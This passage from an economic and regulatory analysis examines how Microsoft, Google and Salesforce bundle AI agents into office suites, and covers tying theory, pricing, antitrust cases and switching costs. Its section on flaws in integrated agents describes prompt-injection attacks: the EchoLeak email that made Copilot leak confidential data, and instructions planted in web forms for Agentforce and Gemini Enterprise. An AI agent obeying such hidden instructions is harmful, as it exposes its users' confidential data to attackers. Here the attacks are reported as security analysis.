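3. Even at a price of $20, the rival can leave customers only $20 better off. The vendor matches this by charging $70 for a package worth $90. It earns $50, and the rival sells nothing.
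4. The rival cannot pay its fixed costs and leaves. The vendor raises the package price to $90 and earns $70.

Customers end up paying more and lose the agent they would have preferred. The plan is weakest during the fight in step 3, when the vendor earns $10 less than it would from separate sales. A rival with enough money might wait for the vendor to give up, so the vendor has to make the bundle hard to undo, for instance by building the agent so deeply into the suite that separating them would be expensive.

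Whinston also found that the plan generally fails if nobody can use the rival's agent without the suite. A better agent then makes the suite more valuable, so the vendor can charge more for it. Agents that work on mail and files in Microsoft 365 are close to this case, which may be one reason Microsoft sells Claude inside Copilot. But an agent that could work on files in any vendor's software might eventually let companies leave the suite. Dennis Carlton and Michael Waldman (2002) showed that a monopolist may tie products to stop a rival from growing into that kind of threat, even when tying brings no immediate gain.

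Barry Nalebuff showed in *Bundling as an Entry Barrier* (2004) that a vendor can keep a newcomer out by bundling, without giving up any profit. Suppose the most a company would pay for the suite is equally likely to be any amount from $0 to $100, and the same is true, independently, for the agent. A vendor that sells them separately earns the most by charging $50 for each, which brings in an average of $50 per company. If it keeps those prices when a newcomer arrives with an equally good agent, the newcomer can charge slightly less than $50 and earn an average of almost $25 per company.

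Now suppose the vendor sells only the pair, for $100. Half of all companies still buy, so it earns $50 per company. But the newcomer can win only companies that want an agent and care little about the suite. The newcomer's most profitable price is about $33, which earns it about $15 per company. If the vendor instead charges about $82, its most profitable price without competition, it earns $54 per company before the newcomer arrives, and the newcomer can earn only about $11. A newcomer that had to spend $12 per company on safety testing could compete with the separate products but not with the $82 bundle. The vendor doesn't need to commit to sacrificing profit to keep the newcomer out, because bundling earns it more even without competition.

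### What a rival has to be worth against E7

Microsoft still sells the parts of E7 separately, so it has not shut rivals out as completely as the vendors in these models. Its US list prices per user per month since July 2026 are $60 for E5, $30 for Copilot, $12 for the Entra Suite and $15 for Agent 365. Together they cost $117, while E7 costs $99, a discount of $18 or 15%. A rival needs to know what a customer would save by leaving out one part:

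| Part left out | List price | Cost of the other three parts | What the part adds to the bill in E7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | $30 | $87 | $12 |
| Agent 365 | $15 | $102 | minus $3 |
| Entra Suite | $12 | $105 | minus $6 |

Suppose the insurer wants E5, Copilot and the Entra Suite, and is comparing Agent 365 with a safer control plane that also costs $15. If Microsoft offered no discount, the insurer would choose the rival even if it were only slightly better. But the three products cost $102 separately, while E7 includes all three and Agent 365 for $99. The insurer will therefore buy E7 whatever it thinks of Agent 365, and will pay for the rival only if it is worth at least $15 more than Agent 365. Microsoft would lose no revenue even if the rival gave its product away.

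Now suppose the insurer wants the other three parts and is comparing Copilot with a safer agent at $30. Copilot adds only $12 to the bill, so the safer agent has to be worth $18 more than Copilot, or its vendor has to cut the price to $12.

In the earlier example, 6% of a careless vendor's customers and 2% of a careful vendor's had a serious incident each year. For a company with 1,000 seats, $18 per seat a month comes to $216,000 a year. If the two agents did the same work, reducing the risk by four percentage points would be worth that much only if an incident cost the company at least $5.4 million. If the company thought there was a 50% chance that the rival was safer, an incident would have to cost at least $10.8 million.

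Some customers face different prices. E5 cost $57 until July, and TTMS's *Microsoft 365 Licensing & Pricing 2026* notes that existing customers keep their contracted prices until renewal. For customers still paying $57, Agent 365 adds nothing to the bill and Copilot adds $15. Microsoft left E7's price unchanged in July, so the $3 increase for E5 pushed the effective price of Agent 365 below zero. SAMexpert also says that E5 customers qualify for an unpublished discount on the Entra Suite. Each dollar of that discount raises the effective prices of Copilot and Agent 365 by a dollar each.

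Promotions, by contrast, lower Copilot's effective price. Until 31 December 2026, customers who buy through Microsoft's resellers can get 10% off a one-year E7 contract for at least 10 seats. The discount rises to 15% for a one-year contract for at least 100 seats or a three-year contract for at least 300. All these offers stop at 9,999 seats, and larger customers negotiate their own prices. At 15% off, E7 costs $84.15, which is less than the $87 list price of its other three parts, so Copilot's effective price is again below zero.

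Microsoft may have bundled Copilot mainly to raise weak sales rather than to weaken rivals. Foley reported in March that only 3% of Microsoft's 450 million commercial customers had bought Copilot before E7. SAMexpert regards bundling as Microsoft's standard response to weak sales, and notes that the company similarly added its phone service and a data analysis tool to E5. This fits Adams and Yellen's theory better than Whinston's, because a discounted package can reach the many customers who value Copilot at less than $30. Before the launch, Shelton (2026) suggested a larger ambition in *Why Microsoft 365 E7 Is More Than Just a New Licensing Tier*. He thought AI's winners might be the companies that control the environment where models run, rather than those with the best models.

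E7 has sold quickly for an expensive product. In July, Microsoft (2026) told investors that hundreds of enterprises had bought millions of seats, and that the accounting firm EY had deployed it to 400,000 employees. By October, thousands of organisations were using it, according to *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (Millward, 2026). E7 still accounts for a small part of the 470 million paid Microsoft 365 seats reported that month in *Microsoft Cloud Powers FY27 Q1 Results* (Redmond, 2026).

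Kelley (2026), in *Reports of the EA's Death Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, writes that Microsoft's quotas reward sales staff for moving customers up to E5, E7 and Copilot. SAMexpert has seen sales staff take E7 straight to top executives, bypassing the IT and procurement teams that would normally assess it. Kelley's firm and SAMexpert both advise Microsoft's customers on contracts, so the selling they see may be more aggressive than usual. But if selling to executives first is common, the people most likely to ask about an agent's safety join the discussion when their superiors already favor the package.

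### How Google and Salesforce package their agents

Google has gone further than Microsoft in bundling. In January 2025, it stopped selling its Gemini assistant as an add-on to Workspace and included it in the business plans. Customers of one popular plan had paid $12 per user for Workspace and another $20 for Gemini, and the new price for both was $14. Switching Gemini off didn't lower the price, so a rival agent had to compete with an effective price of zero. Google also competes for Microsoft's customers. Since October 2025, it has sold Gemini Enterprise, a separate agent platform that connects to files in Microsoft's products as well as its own.

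Salesforce has mostly charged for Agentforce by use. The price was $2 per conversation at the 2024 launch, and Salesforce added an option of 10 cents per action in May 2025. A customer that gives some of the work to another agent saves the full charge for that work, so a safer rival can compete on fairly equal terms. But Salesforce has also offered licences with unlimited use for a flat fee per employee, and a company that has bought them saves nothing by moving one more task elsewhere. Agentforce also runs on Salesforce's platform, so a company can't use it as a standalone product with a competitor's customer records.

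### How integration can make agents safer

Microsoft's *Introducing the First Frontier Suite built on Intelligence + Trust* promotes E7 as "one trusted solution" instead of "multiple tools stitched together". This is a sales pitch, but it has good engineering reasons behind it.

A company's suite already records which employees may open which files. An agent inside the suite can follow those rules, while an outside product may need its own copy, which can go out of date when somebody changes jobs. Agent 365 puts agents in the same directory as the staff and applies the labels that mark documents as confidential. Administrators can manage agents with the tools they already know, and investigators can trace an agent's actions in one log instead of matching up records from several vendors.

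A suite also needs fewer connections to other companies' products. Ten separate programs that all exchange data need up to 45 connections, and each may use credentials that an attacker could steal. In August 2025, attackers stole credentials that linked Drift, a sales chat agent from Salesloft, to its customers' Salesforce accounts. Google's investigators said the theft might have affected more than 700 organisations. An agent built into Salesforce would not have needed that link.

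Finally, bundling can bring controls to companies that would never buy them separately. Suppose a control plane halves incidents at companies that use it, but only one company in ten buys it. Incidents then fall by 5% overall. If a weaker product that prevents 30% of incidents comes free with every suite, and half of the companies set it up, incidents fall by 15%.

E7 does this only for companies that can afford it. A company that already has E5 and Copilot gets both Agent 365 and the Entra Suite for another $9, but a small clinic is unlikely to spend $99 per employee. The clinic would be more likely to get these tools if Microsoft included them for free. In November 2026 Microsoft opened its reports on agents' activity and errors to qualifying subscribers without Agent 365, though Digital Matters' *Microsoft Ignite 2026 for Small Organizations* (2026) notes that the premium features still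 require Agent 365 or E7.

The single control plane also has gaps. Microsoft warns that agents built outside its channels need "additional steps" before they appear in the inventory. In June, Agent 365's protection against attacks on running agents was still in preview.

### Flaws in integrated agents

In June 2025, the security firm Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An outsider could send an employee an email containing hidden instructions. If Copilot later drew on that email to answer a question, it could leak confidential information to the attacker, even if the employee never clicked on anything. Microsoft rated the flaw critical, fixed it and said no customers had been affected.

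The shared permission system would not have stopped this attack, because Copilot was allowed to read both the stranger's email and the confidential files. The attack didn't need a connection to another vendor's product either, since integration had already brought the email and the files together. Integration did help with the repair. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so every customer was protected at once and they didn't have to install anything.

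Other suites have had similar problems. The security firm Noma found that outsiders could plant instructions for Agentforce in a web form and obtain customer records. It later found a comparable flaw in Gemini Enterprise. Salesforce and Google fixed the flaws. In early 2026, Microsoft confirmed that a bug, with no attacker involved, had let Copilot summarise emails that customers had labelled confidential, despite rules that should have prevented it. A company that relies on one set of controls for everything has few other safeguards when those controls fail.

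None of this shows that separate agents are safer. The programmer Simon Willison pointed out in 2025 that any agent is vulnerable if it can read private data, receives text from strangers and can send information out. An outside agent with access to the insurer's mail and files would meet all three conditions. The insurer could reduce the danger by letting its claims agent read only claims. This is easier with a narrow agent than with an assistant valued mainly for searching everything, though administrators can restrict a suite's agents too. Published flaws are also a poor way to compare products, because researchers examine popular ones more closely.

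### How the agent's safety drops out of the decision

A package can combine an excellent mail service and good identity tools with a mediocre agent. When the insurer considers E7, it compares $99 with its current bill and looks at dozens of features. It has less reason to spend weeks testing the agent, because the results would rarely change the decision.

The security team's veto is also weaker. If the team rejects a start-up's agent, the insurer loses only that agent, but if it rejects E7, the insurer also loses a discount on security tools that the team wants. The team could accept the suite and switch the agent off, but the claims department would then ask why it couldn't use something the company had already paid for.

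Selling an agent separately encourages buyers to compare it with competitors, though not necessarily on safety. When Microsoft began offering Copilot without the suite, it advertised "enterprise-grade security" but compared Copilot with competitors on price. Citing a report by the research firm GigaOm, it said Copilot was 84% cheaper than Claude for an everyday user at comparable quality.

Lost sales can also make specialists' agents less safe. In the earlier example, a testing programme cost $5 million a year, or $50 a seat for a vendor with 100,000 seats. If bundling takes away 80% of those seats, the same programme costs $250 per remaining seat. The vendor then has to test less or raise its price, which loses more customers.

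A specialist can sometimes sell through the suite instead, as Anthropic does through Copilot. This could help safety, because Microsoft can test models far more thoroughly than the insurer can, and it chooses models for many customers. Millward reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Nadella, told investors in October that 90% of Copilot queries used the automatic choice of model. If Microsoft gave safety enough weight in that choice, a safer model could win a lot of business without persuading any insurer. But Microsoft does not list safety among the criteria it advertises for the automatic choice. A specialist in control planes will find it harder to sell through the suite, because Microsoft would rather sell its own control plane.

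### When many companies share a weakness

Daniel Geer and colleagues (2003) warned in *CyberInsecurity: The Cost of Monopoly* that a single flaw in Microsoft's software could disable a large share of computers at once because so many of them ran it. Agents in widely used suites create the same risk.

Suppose 1,000 companies use agents, and each agent product has a 5% chance a year of a flaw that attackers exploit against all its users. On average, 50 companies a year suffer an attack, whether all 1,000 use the same product or divide equally among ten products with unrelated flaws. But with one product, there is a 5% chance that all 1,000 suffer an attack in the same year. With ten, that chance is about one in ten trillion, although there is a 40% chance that at least one group of 100 suffers an attack.

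An individual company faces a 5% risk either way, so it has no reason to pay for variety, even though other people benefit from it. If one insurer has to shut down its claims agent, its customers may wait a few days while specialists repair the damage, but if all insurers have to do so in the same week, there may not be enough specialists. A product with 1,000 users is also a more attractive target than one with 100, because an attacker who finds a flaw can use it against more victims.

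A large vendor can offset some of this by spending more on testing. If it cuts the chance of a flaw from 5% to 2%, the average number of victims falls from 50 to 20 a year. Whether this reduction justifies a 2% chance of all 1,000 companies failing together depends on how much worse that is than their failing one after another.

Companies that buy from specialists can still end up depending on the same software. Many had separately chosen CrowdStrike, a security specialist. In July 2024, a faulty CrowdStrike update accidentally crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks. Agents from different vendors can also run on the same model, as Microsoft's Copilot Cowork and Anthropic's Claude Cowork do. Hidden instructions that work on one might also work on the other, though the damage would depend on what each agent could access.

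Microsoft told investors in July that it was building a system in which "every model is substitutable", so that the system could keep working if one became unavailable. Swapping models would also help if one model turned out to have a dangerous flaw. It would help less with a flaw in the software that connects all the models to customers' files. EchoLeak was partly such a flaw, because it depended on how Copilot gathered material and displayed its answers.

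## What courts and competition authorities have decided about software bundles

A bundle like Microsoft's E7 can save customers money and also keep a better rival out of the market. Courts and regulators have dealt with this problem for decades, mostly in disputes about browsers, media players and chat programs. They worked out when a vendor may build one product into another, but they rarely asked which competing product was safer.

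### The test for tying

American and European law differ in detail, but a tying case usually has five elements:

1. There are two separate products. The usual evidence is that customers would want to buy the second one on its own.
2. The vendor has market power over the first product, so customers cannot easily do without it.
3. The vendor coerces customers, by refusing to sell the first product without the second.
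4. The tie forecloses competition, because it denies rivals enough customers, or enough access to customers, to compete.
5. The vendor has no good justification, such as a technical improvement it could not achieve any other way.

Security could matter to the fourth element if the rival that loses its customers makes the safer product, and to the fifth if integration itself makes the product safer.

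Coercion is the hardest element to prove against E7, because Microsoft also sells the parts separately. Some American courts apply another test to discounted bundles, taken from a hospital case, *Cascade Health Solutions v. PeaceHealth* (2008). They subtract the whole discount from the price of the product that faces competition and compare the result with the vendor's cost of supplying that product. At list prices, the result for Agent 365 is below zero, so E7 would fail the test. A rival that sued would still have to prove that Microsoft had monopoly power or was close to getting it, and that the discount had harmed competition. Large customers also negotiate their own prices, which could change the result.

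### The browser inside Windows

In the mid-1990s most people browsed the web with Netscape Navigator. Microsoft feared that developers would start writing programs for the browser instead of for Windows, so it built its own browser, Internet Explorer, into Windows and made it hard to remove. The US government and a group of states sued in 1998. The trial judge, Thomas Penfield Jackson, ruled that Microsoft had illegally protected its Windows monopoly and illegally tied the browser to Windows.

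In *United States v. Microsoft* (2001), a federal appeals court upheld the core of the monopoly ruling but set aside the tying ruling. The trial judge had followed older cases that treated tying as illegal "per se", which meant that a court would condemn a tie once the required elements were proven, without weighing its benefits. The appeals court thought this was the wrong rule for software that other programs run on.

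The court's main objection concerned the test for separate products. If two products are cheaper or better together, sellers in a competitive market will all combine them, and soon hardly anyone will ask for the second one alone. Continuing demand for it alone therefore suggests that tying has little benefit. But when a vendor is the first to combine two products in a new way, customers are still used to buying them separately, so an automatic ban could block the combination before anyone found out whether it was an improvement. The court also noted that other makers of operating systems included browsers. It had too little experience of such software to assume that integration usually did more harm than good, so it sent the claim back for a judge to weigh the harms against the benefits. The government dropped the claim a few months later, before any judge had done so.

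An agent in an office suite raises the same difficulty. Companies buy agents separately today, but in ten years an office suite without one may seem as odd as an operating system without a browser.

The court was stricter about how Microsoft had integrated the browser. Microsoft left Internet Explorer off the list of programs that users could remove, and mixed its code into files that Windows needed. Microsoft gave no good reason for either, and the court held both illegal under monopoly law. But it accepted Microsoft's technical reasons for sometimes opening Internet Explorer when the user had chosen another browser.

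At trial, Jackson found that by mixing the code more than necessary, Microsoft had made it easier for a virus that entered through the browser to infect the rest of the system. Integration created a similar danger in EchoLeak, the 2025 flaw in Copilot. But the appeals court's reasoning about the mixed code concerned computer makers, who were less likely to install a second browser if they couldn't remove the first. The settlement that ended the case required Microsoft to disclose interfaces that its own programs used to work with Windows, except for parts whose disclosure would compromise the security of particular antivirus, encryption or authentication systems.

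### The media player and the server

The European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, decided a similar case in 2004. Microsoft included Windows Media Player in Windows, and makers of rival players such as RealPlayer complained. Because users could download rival players free of charge, the Commission examined whether the tie harmed competition rather than assuming it did. It reasoned that because Microsoft's player was on nearly every new PC, music and video companies would favour its format regardless of quality, and users would then need the player. Microsoft argued that developers and users benefited from having a player built in. The Commission replied that computer makers could provide the same benefit by installing a player themselves, without Microsoft choosing which one. An EU court upheld the decision in 2007.

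The Commission fined Microsoft €497 million and ordered it to offer a version of Windows without Windows Media Player. Microsoft sold this version, Windows XP N, at the same price as the full one, so computer makers had no reason to choose it. By its own count, Microsoft had sold fewer than 2,000 copies by April 2006, compared with about 35 million copies of ordinary XP in Europe.

The other half of the decision worked better, though slowly. Microsoft had refused to tell makers of rival server software how Windows computers shared files and printers and identified users. The Commission ordered it to disclose this, then fined it another €280.5 million in 2006 and €899 million in 2008 (later reduced to €860 million) for failing to comply properly. The developers of Samba, a free program that lets other servers work with Windows computers, got the documentation in late 2007. Five years later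 they released a version that could replace the Windows server holding a company's list of users and their permissions.

Security was not the deciding issue in either half of the case. But an outside agent or control plane depends on similar information today, because it has to identify each employee and check what that employee may open.

### Teams and Slack

The workplace chat service Slack complained to the European Commission in 2020 that Microsoft gave its competing service, Teams, an unfair advantage by including it in the office suite (SiliconANGLE, *Microsoft avoids EU fine by agreeing to unbundle Teams from Microsoft 365*, 2025). The Commission was concerned that Microsoft had been tying Teams to its online versions of Word, Excel, PowerPoint and Outlook since at least April 2019, according to the law firm Hausfeld's *No more Teams huddle*.

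In October 2023, Microsoft began selling European companies its suites without Teams for €2 less per user a month, while charging €5 for Teams alone. A company that replaced Teams with a rival at €5 therefore paid €3 more than before. According to the law firm Loyens & Loeff, the European Commission considered these first changes insufficient. Microsoft then offered further changes to avoid a fine that could have reached 10% of its worldwide turnover.

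The European Commission accepted Microsoft's final offer on 12 September 2025. Microsoft agreed to sell suites without Teams at a lower price. After rivals and customers commented on its first proposal, it also agreed to widen the price gap by 50% for some suites. Under the technical terms listed in the Commission's *Commission accepts commitments offered by Microsoft to address competition concerns*, rivals may build the web versions of Word, Excel and PowerPoint into their own products and place those products prominently inside Microsoft's main office programs. European customers may move their Teams messages to a competing service.

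The commitments last seven years, or ten for those on interoperability and data, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. EUbusiness reports that a trustee monitors them and that rivals can take a dispute to fast-track arbitration if the trustee can't settle it. Microsoft applied the new prices worldwide from 1 November 2025. It also priced a suite for frontline workers, such as shop staff, at €1 less without Teams, though the commitments didn't cover that suite.

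Because the Commission accepted Microsoft's commitments, it never ruled that the company had broken the law, and no court tested its theory. The theory is still relevant to agents. The Commission thought that customers' freedom to use Slack alongside Teams did rivals little good, because most customers settle on one product over time, and they would probably choose Teams because it was already installed and seemed free.

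It is unclear how many customers have dropped Teams since the commitments. A low number wouldn't show that customers preferred Teams, because a company that chose it in 2020 had built up five years of messages and habits by the time the case ended. The Coalition for Fair Software Licensing's *CFSL submission on invitation to comment* (2026) cites the case as evidence that late intervention doesn't work. The Coalition campaigns against Microsoft's licensing terms and wants faster action, but the dates support its argument, since the dispute lasted longer than Microsoft has been selling Copilot.

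The commitments cover price, technical access and data. They make it cheaper for a customer who cares about security to leave Teams, but they do not help that customer find out whether Slack is more secure.

### Britain's investigation of Microsoft

The earlier cases were slow partly because the authorities had to build a case about Microsoft's past conduct. Britain's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 lets the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) act sooner. The CMA can designate a large firm as having strategic market status in a digital activity if the firm has substantial, entrenched market power there and a position of strategic significance. The CMA can then impose conduct requirements, which are rules written for that firm, to prevent future harm. CMA (2026) stresses that a designation doesn't assume wrongdoing.

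The CMA opened an investigation into Microsoft's business software on 14 May 2026. In June it published the first responses, in which 25 organisations supported designation (Adshead, 2026, *Overwhelming support for Microsoft SMS designation in CMA responses*). On 16 October it proposed to designate Microsoft. The proposal covers products that more than a million British businesses and public bodies use (Salvador, 2026, *UK regulator proposes new oversight of Microsoft business software*). The CMA added the responses to its *Proposed decision* (2026) page on 2 December. The page gives 13 February 2027 as the deadline for a final decision, but the CMA can extend an investigation by up to three months for special reasons.

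The investigation covers five activities. The CMA's *Strategic Market Status Investigation into Microsoft’s business software ecosystem* (2026), which invited comments in May, gives an idea of their size in Britain:

| Activity | Main products | Scale in the UK |
|---|---|---|
| Office suite | Word, Excel, PowerPoint, Outlook, Teams | 20–30 million users at work |
| PC operating system | Windows | 15–25 million users of packages that include it |
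| Server operating system | Windows Server | 30–40% of operating system use on Azure, Microsoft's cloud |
| Databases | SQL Server | $0.5–1 billion in revenue |
| Security software | Entra, Active Directory, Intune, Defender | 20–30 million users; $1–1.5 billion in revenue |

The CMA may treat all five as one activity because companies combine them to work "effectively, securely and at scale". Grouping them would suit the market for agents, since an agent that handles claims may read mail from the first activity, update a database from the fourth and depend on the fifth for its permissions.

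Security software is new to this line of cases. The products in the last row control access to files and look for signs of attack, so they are a large part of what keeps an agent within its limits. If Microsoft shut rivals out of that market, buyers could lose a safer way to supervise their agents, not just a cheaper chat program.

### Copilot and Agent 365

The CMA included Copilot's features in Word, Excel, Outlook and similar programs from the start, as well as the assistant in the separate Copilot app. It left open how far Microsoft's other AI products belonged in each of the five activities. The CMA's *Notice under section 11(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* defines the activities by what the software does rather than by brand, so that they will cover new products with the same functions.

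The CMA's list of products likely to be in scope does not include Agent 365, which had gone on sale only two weeks earlier. It is debatable whether the CMA's definition of security software covers it. The definition refers to controlling access "for individuals and devices", and an agent is neither. But Agent 365 gives agents identities in Entra, which is on the list, and the definition also includes detecting threats. An explicit mention of agents would settle this. Anonymous provider of AI services (2026), a competitor's response submitted in June, asked the CMA to go further and cover any Microsoft AI that draws on a company's work data, even if it has no screen for people to use.

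EconoTimes' *CMA Publishes Microsoft Software Review Responses Ahead of 2027 Decision* (2026) reports that the CMA's plan for possible follow-up work includes AI features in office tools and security software, as well as interoperability, communications programs and the cost of running Microsoft's software on rival clouds. That cost has been at the centre of the review, so rules on agents may have to wait. In November the CMA also began asking cloud developers how they manage identities and access, according to its *Business software and cloud services* (2026) page.

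### Interfaces, defaults and discounts

The AI provider's main complaint is about access to customers' data. An agent's usefulness depends on the mail, meetings and files it can draw on, and many British companies keep these in Microsoft's products. Microsoft's own agents reach them through Work IQ. The provider says that an outside agent gets a poorer connection, and that the customer may need a Copilot licence to let it use Work IQ at all. The insurer would then have to pay for Copilot to get the most from a competing agent. The standalone version of Copilot doesn't address this complaint, which is about companies that have Microsoft 365 and want another firm's agent.

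The provider also objects to Microsoft's defaults. Microsoft can put Copilot inside Word or a Teams meeting, where employees see it first, while rivals can offer only add-ons that are harder to find. Most business licences include the basic Copilot Chat at no extra cost, so employees get used to Copilot before their employer has compared it with anything else. An anonymous provider of enterprise software likewise wants the CMA to consider the harm to competition from agents that Microsoft includes in its suites.

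The Coalition's complaint about discounts concerns security products. Microsoft includes Entra's identity service and Intune, which manages employees' devices, in its main business suites. The Coalition argues that customers therefore see them as free and have little reason to buy competing products. It also says Microsoft lets Entra work with its older user directory in ways it doesn't allow competing services to.

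Microsoft opposes designation. According to EconoTimes, it argues that customers choose its products for their value and can use alternatives alongside them, that the proposed scope is too broad, and that commercial success doesn't prove entrenched market power. The last point is fair, because a popular product and a protected one can have the same market share. The point about alternatives is weaker if the Commission was right about Teams, since customers may try several agents and still settle on the one that came with the suite. Agents could differ from chat programs, though, because a company might well use one agent for coding and another for claims, whereas two chat programs split the staff into groups that can't reach each other.

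The CMA has not adopted the rivals' complaints as findings. In its May document, it asks about all three subjects and accepts that bundles can be convenient and cheap.

### Security as a reason to keep rivals out

In the same document, the CMA recognises that integration can have "legitimate security and performance benefits" and asks how to balance openness with security, privacy and reliability. It treats security mostly as a possible reason for Microsoft to restrict access. It hopes competition will bring better deals, more innovation and higher productivity. It put six questions to the public, none of them about whether competition would make agents safer.

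Microsoft competes on security. On a web page comparing Copilot with Claude, it says that Anthropic's Cowork created files on the user's own computer, "introducing security risks". Spataro made the same point to Fortune, calling Copilot Cowork's use of the cloud "a feature, not a bug". Anthropic chose to run its agent on employees' computers, and this does raise security problems for a large company. But Spataro also said that Claude Cowork lacked access to companies' data in the cloud. When that data is in Microsoft 365, Microsoft has some control over how well outsiders can reach it. If an outside agent has to work with copies of files because it can't get a proper connection to the originals, part of Copilot's security advantage comes from Microsoft's restrictions.

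The Coalition suggests that a real security measure, as opposed to an excuse, should apply to Microsoft's own products on equivalent terms and restrict rivals no more than its purpose requires. If Microsoft stopped all agents from reading confidential files and mail from strangers in the same task, the rule would hamper Copilot as much as its rivals, and it would block attacks like EchoLeak. The rule would be hard to defend if Microsoft imposed it only on outside agents, because Copilot was vulnerable to the same attack.

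Equal treatment is harder to define when the risks differ. Microsoft can inspect Copilot's code, monitor its behaviour and repair it quickly, but it can do little of this for a start-up's agent. The theft of Drift's credentials in 2025 showed how much damage a poorly protected connection can do. Microsoft could reasonably require an outside agent to pass a security test and keep logs, and reserve the right to disconnect it in an emergency. These conditions would be equivalent if they also applied to Copilot and someone other than Microsoft judged the results.

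After a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed Windows computers in July 2024, a Microsoft spokesman blamed an undertaking that the company had given the European Commission in 2009. It required Microsoft to give makers of security software the same access to Windows that its own security products had. CrowdStrike's program ran so deep inside Windows that a fault in it could crash the whole computer. The Commission answered that Microsoft was free to change its security arrangements and had never raised a security concern about the undertaking. The undertaking's terms would have let Microsoft reduce the risk by limiting how deeply security software ran in Windows, provided it applied the same limits to its own products.

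The AI provider wants a similar rule for agents, under which Microsoft's own AI products would use only interfaces that are open to everyone. A regulator could check compliance fairly easily, and Microsoft would have a reason to keep the interfaces working well, since its own products would depend on them. Fixing a shared interface would also protect every agent that used it. The danger is that many more agents, some of them carelessly built, would get the same access as Copilot to a company's mail and files.

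British law leaves room for a security defence. If the CMA accuses a designated firm of breaking a conduct requirement, the firm can argue that its conduct benefits users, that the benefits outweigh the harm, and that it could not achieve them any other way. Microsoft would have to support this argument with evidence, from which outsiders might learn more about the safety of its agents.

### The American inquiry

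In November 2024, Bloomberg reported that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had opened a broad antitrust investigation into Microsoft, covering cloud services, software licences, security products and AI. In February 2026, Bloomberg reported that the FTC had recently sent Microsoft's competitors formal demands for information, including questions about how Microsoft bundled AI, security and identity software with Windows and Office.

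These are nearly the same products that the CMA is examining, but the FTC has no equivalent of strategic market status. To win a contested case, it would have to prove that Microsoft broke the law. If it claimed that Microsoft tied an agent to Windows, the 2001 judgment would probably require a court to weigh the benefits of integration, and Microsoft could cite security as one of them. The FTC could answer that the bundle had shut out a safer product, if it had found one and could measure the difference in safety.

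### Whether unbundling would help a safer agent

Suppose a safer agent costs $5 more per seat each month than the suite's agent and prevents an average of $15 in losses. If the insurer also gives up an $18 discount by leaving out the suite's agent, the safer agent costs it $23 more. The insurer will refuse to buy the safer agent even if it is certain of the $15 benefit, because the extra cost is higher. If a regulator removes the discount, the safer agent costs only $5 more, and an insurer that recognises its value will buy it, but one that sees no difference in safety will still choose the cheaper agent.

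Unbundling therefore reduces the amount of evidence a safer vendor has to provide, but the vendor still has to provide some. Without the discount, the insurer only has to believe that the chance of the rival being as safe as it says is more than one in three, because a third of $15 is $5. With the discount, no amount of evidence is enough. A good test of agents and an order to unbundle could therefore work together even if neither would achieve anything alone.

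If the order comes without better evidence, vendors will compete mostly on price and capability. A regulator that measured success by the number of customers who switched would count a switch to a cheaper, less safe agent as a success.

The pricing terms of an order also matter. Windows XP N failed because customers saved nothing by choosing it, and the first discount for leaving out Teams was less than half the price of Teams alone. The CMA has said that rules on bundles could aim to let customers choose alternatives "without any commercial penalty". For the insurer, this would mean that leaving out Copilot or Agent 365 saved about as much as buying that product separately would cost.

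Interoperability could do more for safety than a lower price if it extends to the products that supervise agents. If an independent control plane could monitor everything Copilot did, as Agent 365 can, the insurer could check Microsoft's agent with a product from a firm that had no interest in making it look good. A firm that supervised agents for hundreds of customers could also compare how often each agent exceeded its permissions, producing evidence that no single customer can gather. Because the logs would contain confidential information, customers would have to agree to share results, and Microsoft could reasonably set security conditions.

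Conduct requirements may also serve the aim of "trust and transparency", and the Act lets the CMA order a designated firm to give users clear and accurate information about its products. The CMA could require Microsoft to publish how often Copilot follows hidden instructions in a standard test, or how many serious incidents its customers have reported. The test would have to be one that Microsoft could not easily prepare for. The order would cover only Microsoft, so the insurer would learn little about the start-up's agent unless the start-up chose to publish the same figures.

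## Switching costs, and when reputation keeps a vendor careful

Even if a regulator removed the suite's discount and a good test showed that a rival agent was safer, the insurer would still have to pay for the move. Economists call the money, time and risk involved in changing vendors a switching cost. High switching costs let a vendor treat its existing customers worse than it would treat new ones. But they also make those customers more profitable, which gives the vendor a reason to keep them.

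### Bargains first, worse terms later

Paul Klemperer's *Markets with Consumer Switching Costs* (1987) set out the standard theory. Once customers have settled on a vendor, it can charge them more than a new vendor would, because leaving is expensive. Vendors anticipate this, so they compete hard for new customers and may sell to them at a loss. Joseph Farrell and Klemperer later called the pattern "bargains-then-ripoffs".

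Suppose that leaving an agent costs $300 a seat and the buyer plans three years ahead. The incumbent can then charge up to $100 a seat more each year than an equally good rival before the buyer gains by leaving. That comes to $300 over three years, so vendors might offer as much as $300 off a seat to win a new customer. If they do, the customer pays about the same in the end as it would without switching costs. Klemperer, however, thought that switching costs tend to raise prices overall.

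The same limit applies to safety. The incumbent's agent can cost the buyer up to $100 more a seat each year in expected harm than a rival's before the buyer leaves. For a company with 1,000 seats, that is $100,000 a year. In the earlier example, 6% of a careless vendor's customers had a serious incident each year, compared with 2% of a careful vendor's. At those rates, the company would leave the careless vendor only if an incident cost it more than $2.5 million, or $5 million if it thought there was only a 50% chance that the rival was safer. The limit also depends on how far ahead the company plans. It falls to $60 a seat each year for a company that looks five years ahead, and rises to $300 for one that has to recover the cost of switching within a single year's budget.

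A vendor doesn't necessarily use this freedom to neglect safety, because raising the price may pay better. In the earlier example, careless vendors spent $50 a seat less than careful ones, and buyers who knew the difference valued their agents $70 less. An incumbent with $100 of room could gain the following amounts per seat each year:

| | Customers see the extra harm | Customers don't see it |
|---|---|---|
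| Stay careful and raise the price by $100 | $100 | $100 |
| Save $50 on safety and raise the price as far as possible | $80 | $150 |

If customers see the harm, it offsets $70 of the $100, so a careless vendor can raise its price by only $30 and would earn more by staying careful. If they don't see it, the vendor can be careless and still raise its price by the full $100. Lock-in therefore leads mainly to high prices when customers can see how safe the product is, and also to poor safety when they can't.

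Contracts can change this, because a three-year agreement with a fixed price protects the insurer from a price rise but rarely limits how often the agent may follow a stranger's instructions. The vendor then can't raise the price, but it can still save $50 by testing less, and the insurer would stay even if it noticed.

When buyers can't tell how safe an agent is, careless vendors also have an advantage in competing for new customers. Over three years, a careful vendor expects to earn an extra $300 from each locked-in seat, while a careless one expects $450, so the careless vendor can afford a bigger opening discount. When the insurer signs, it sees the full discount but not the harm it will pay for later.

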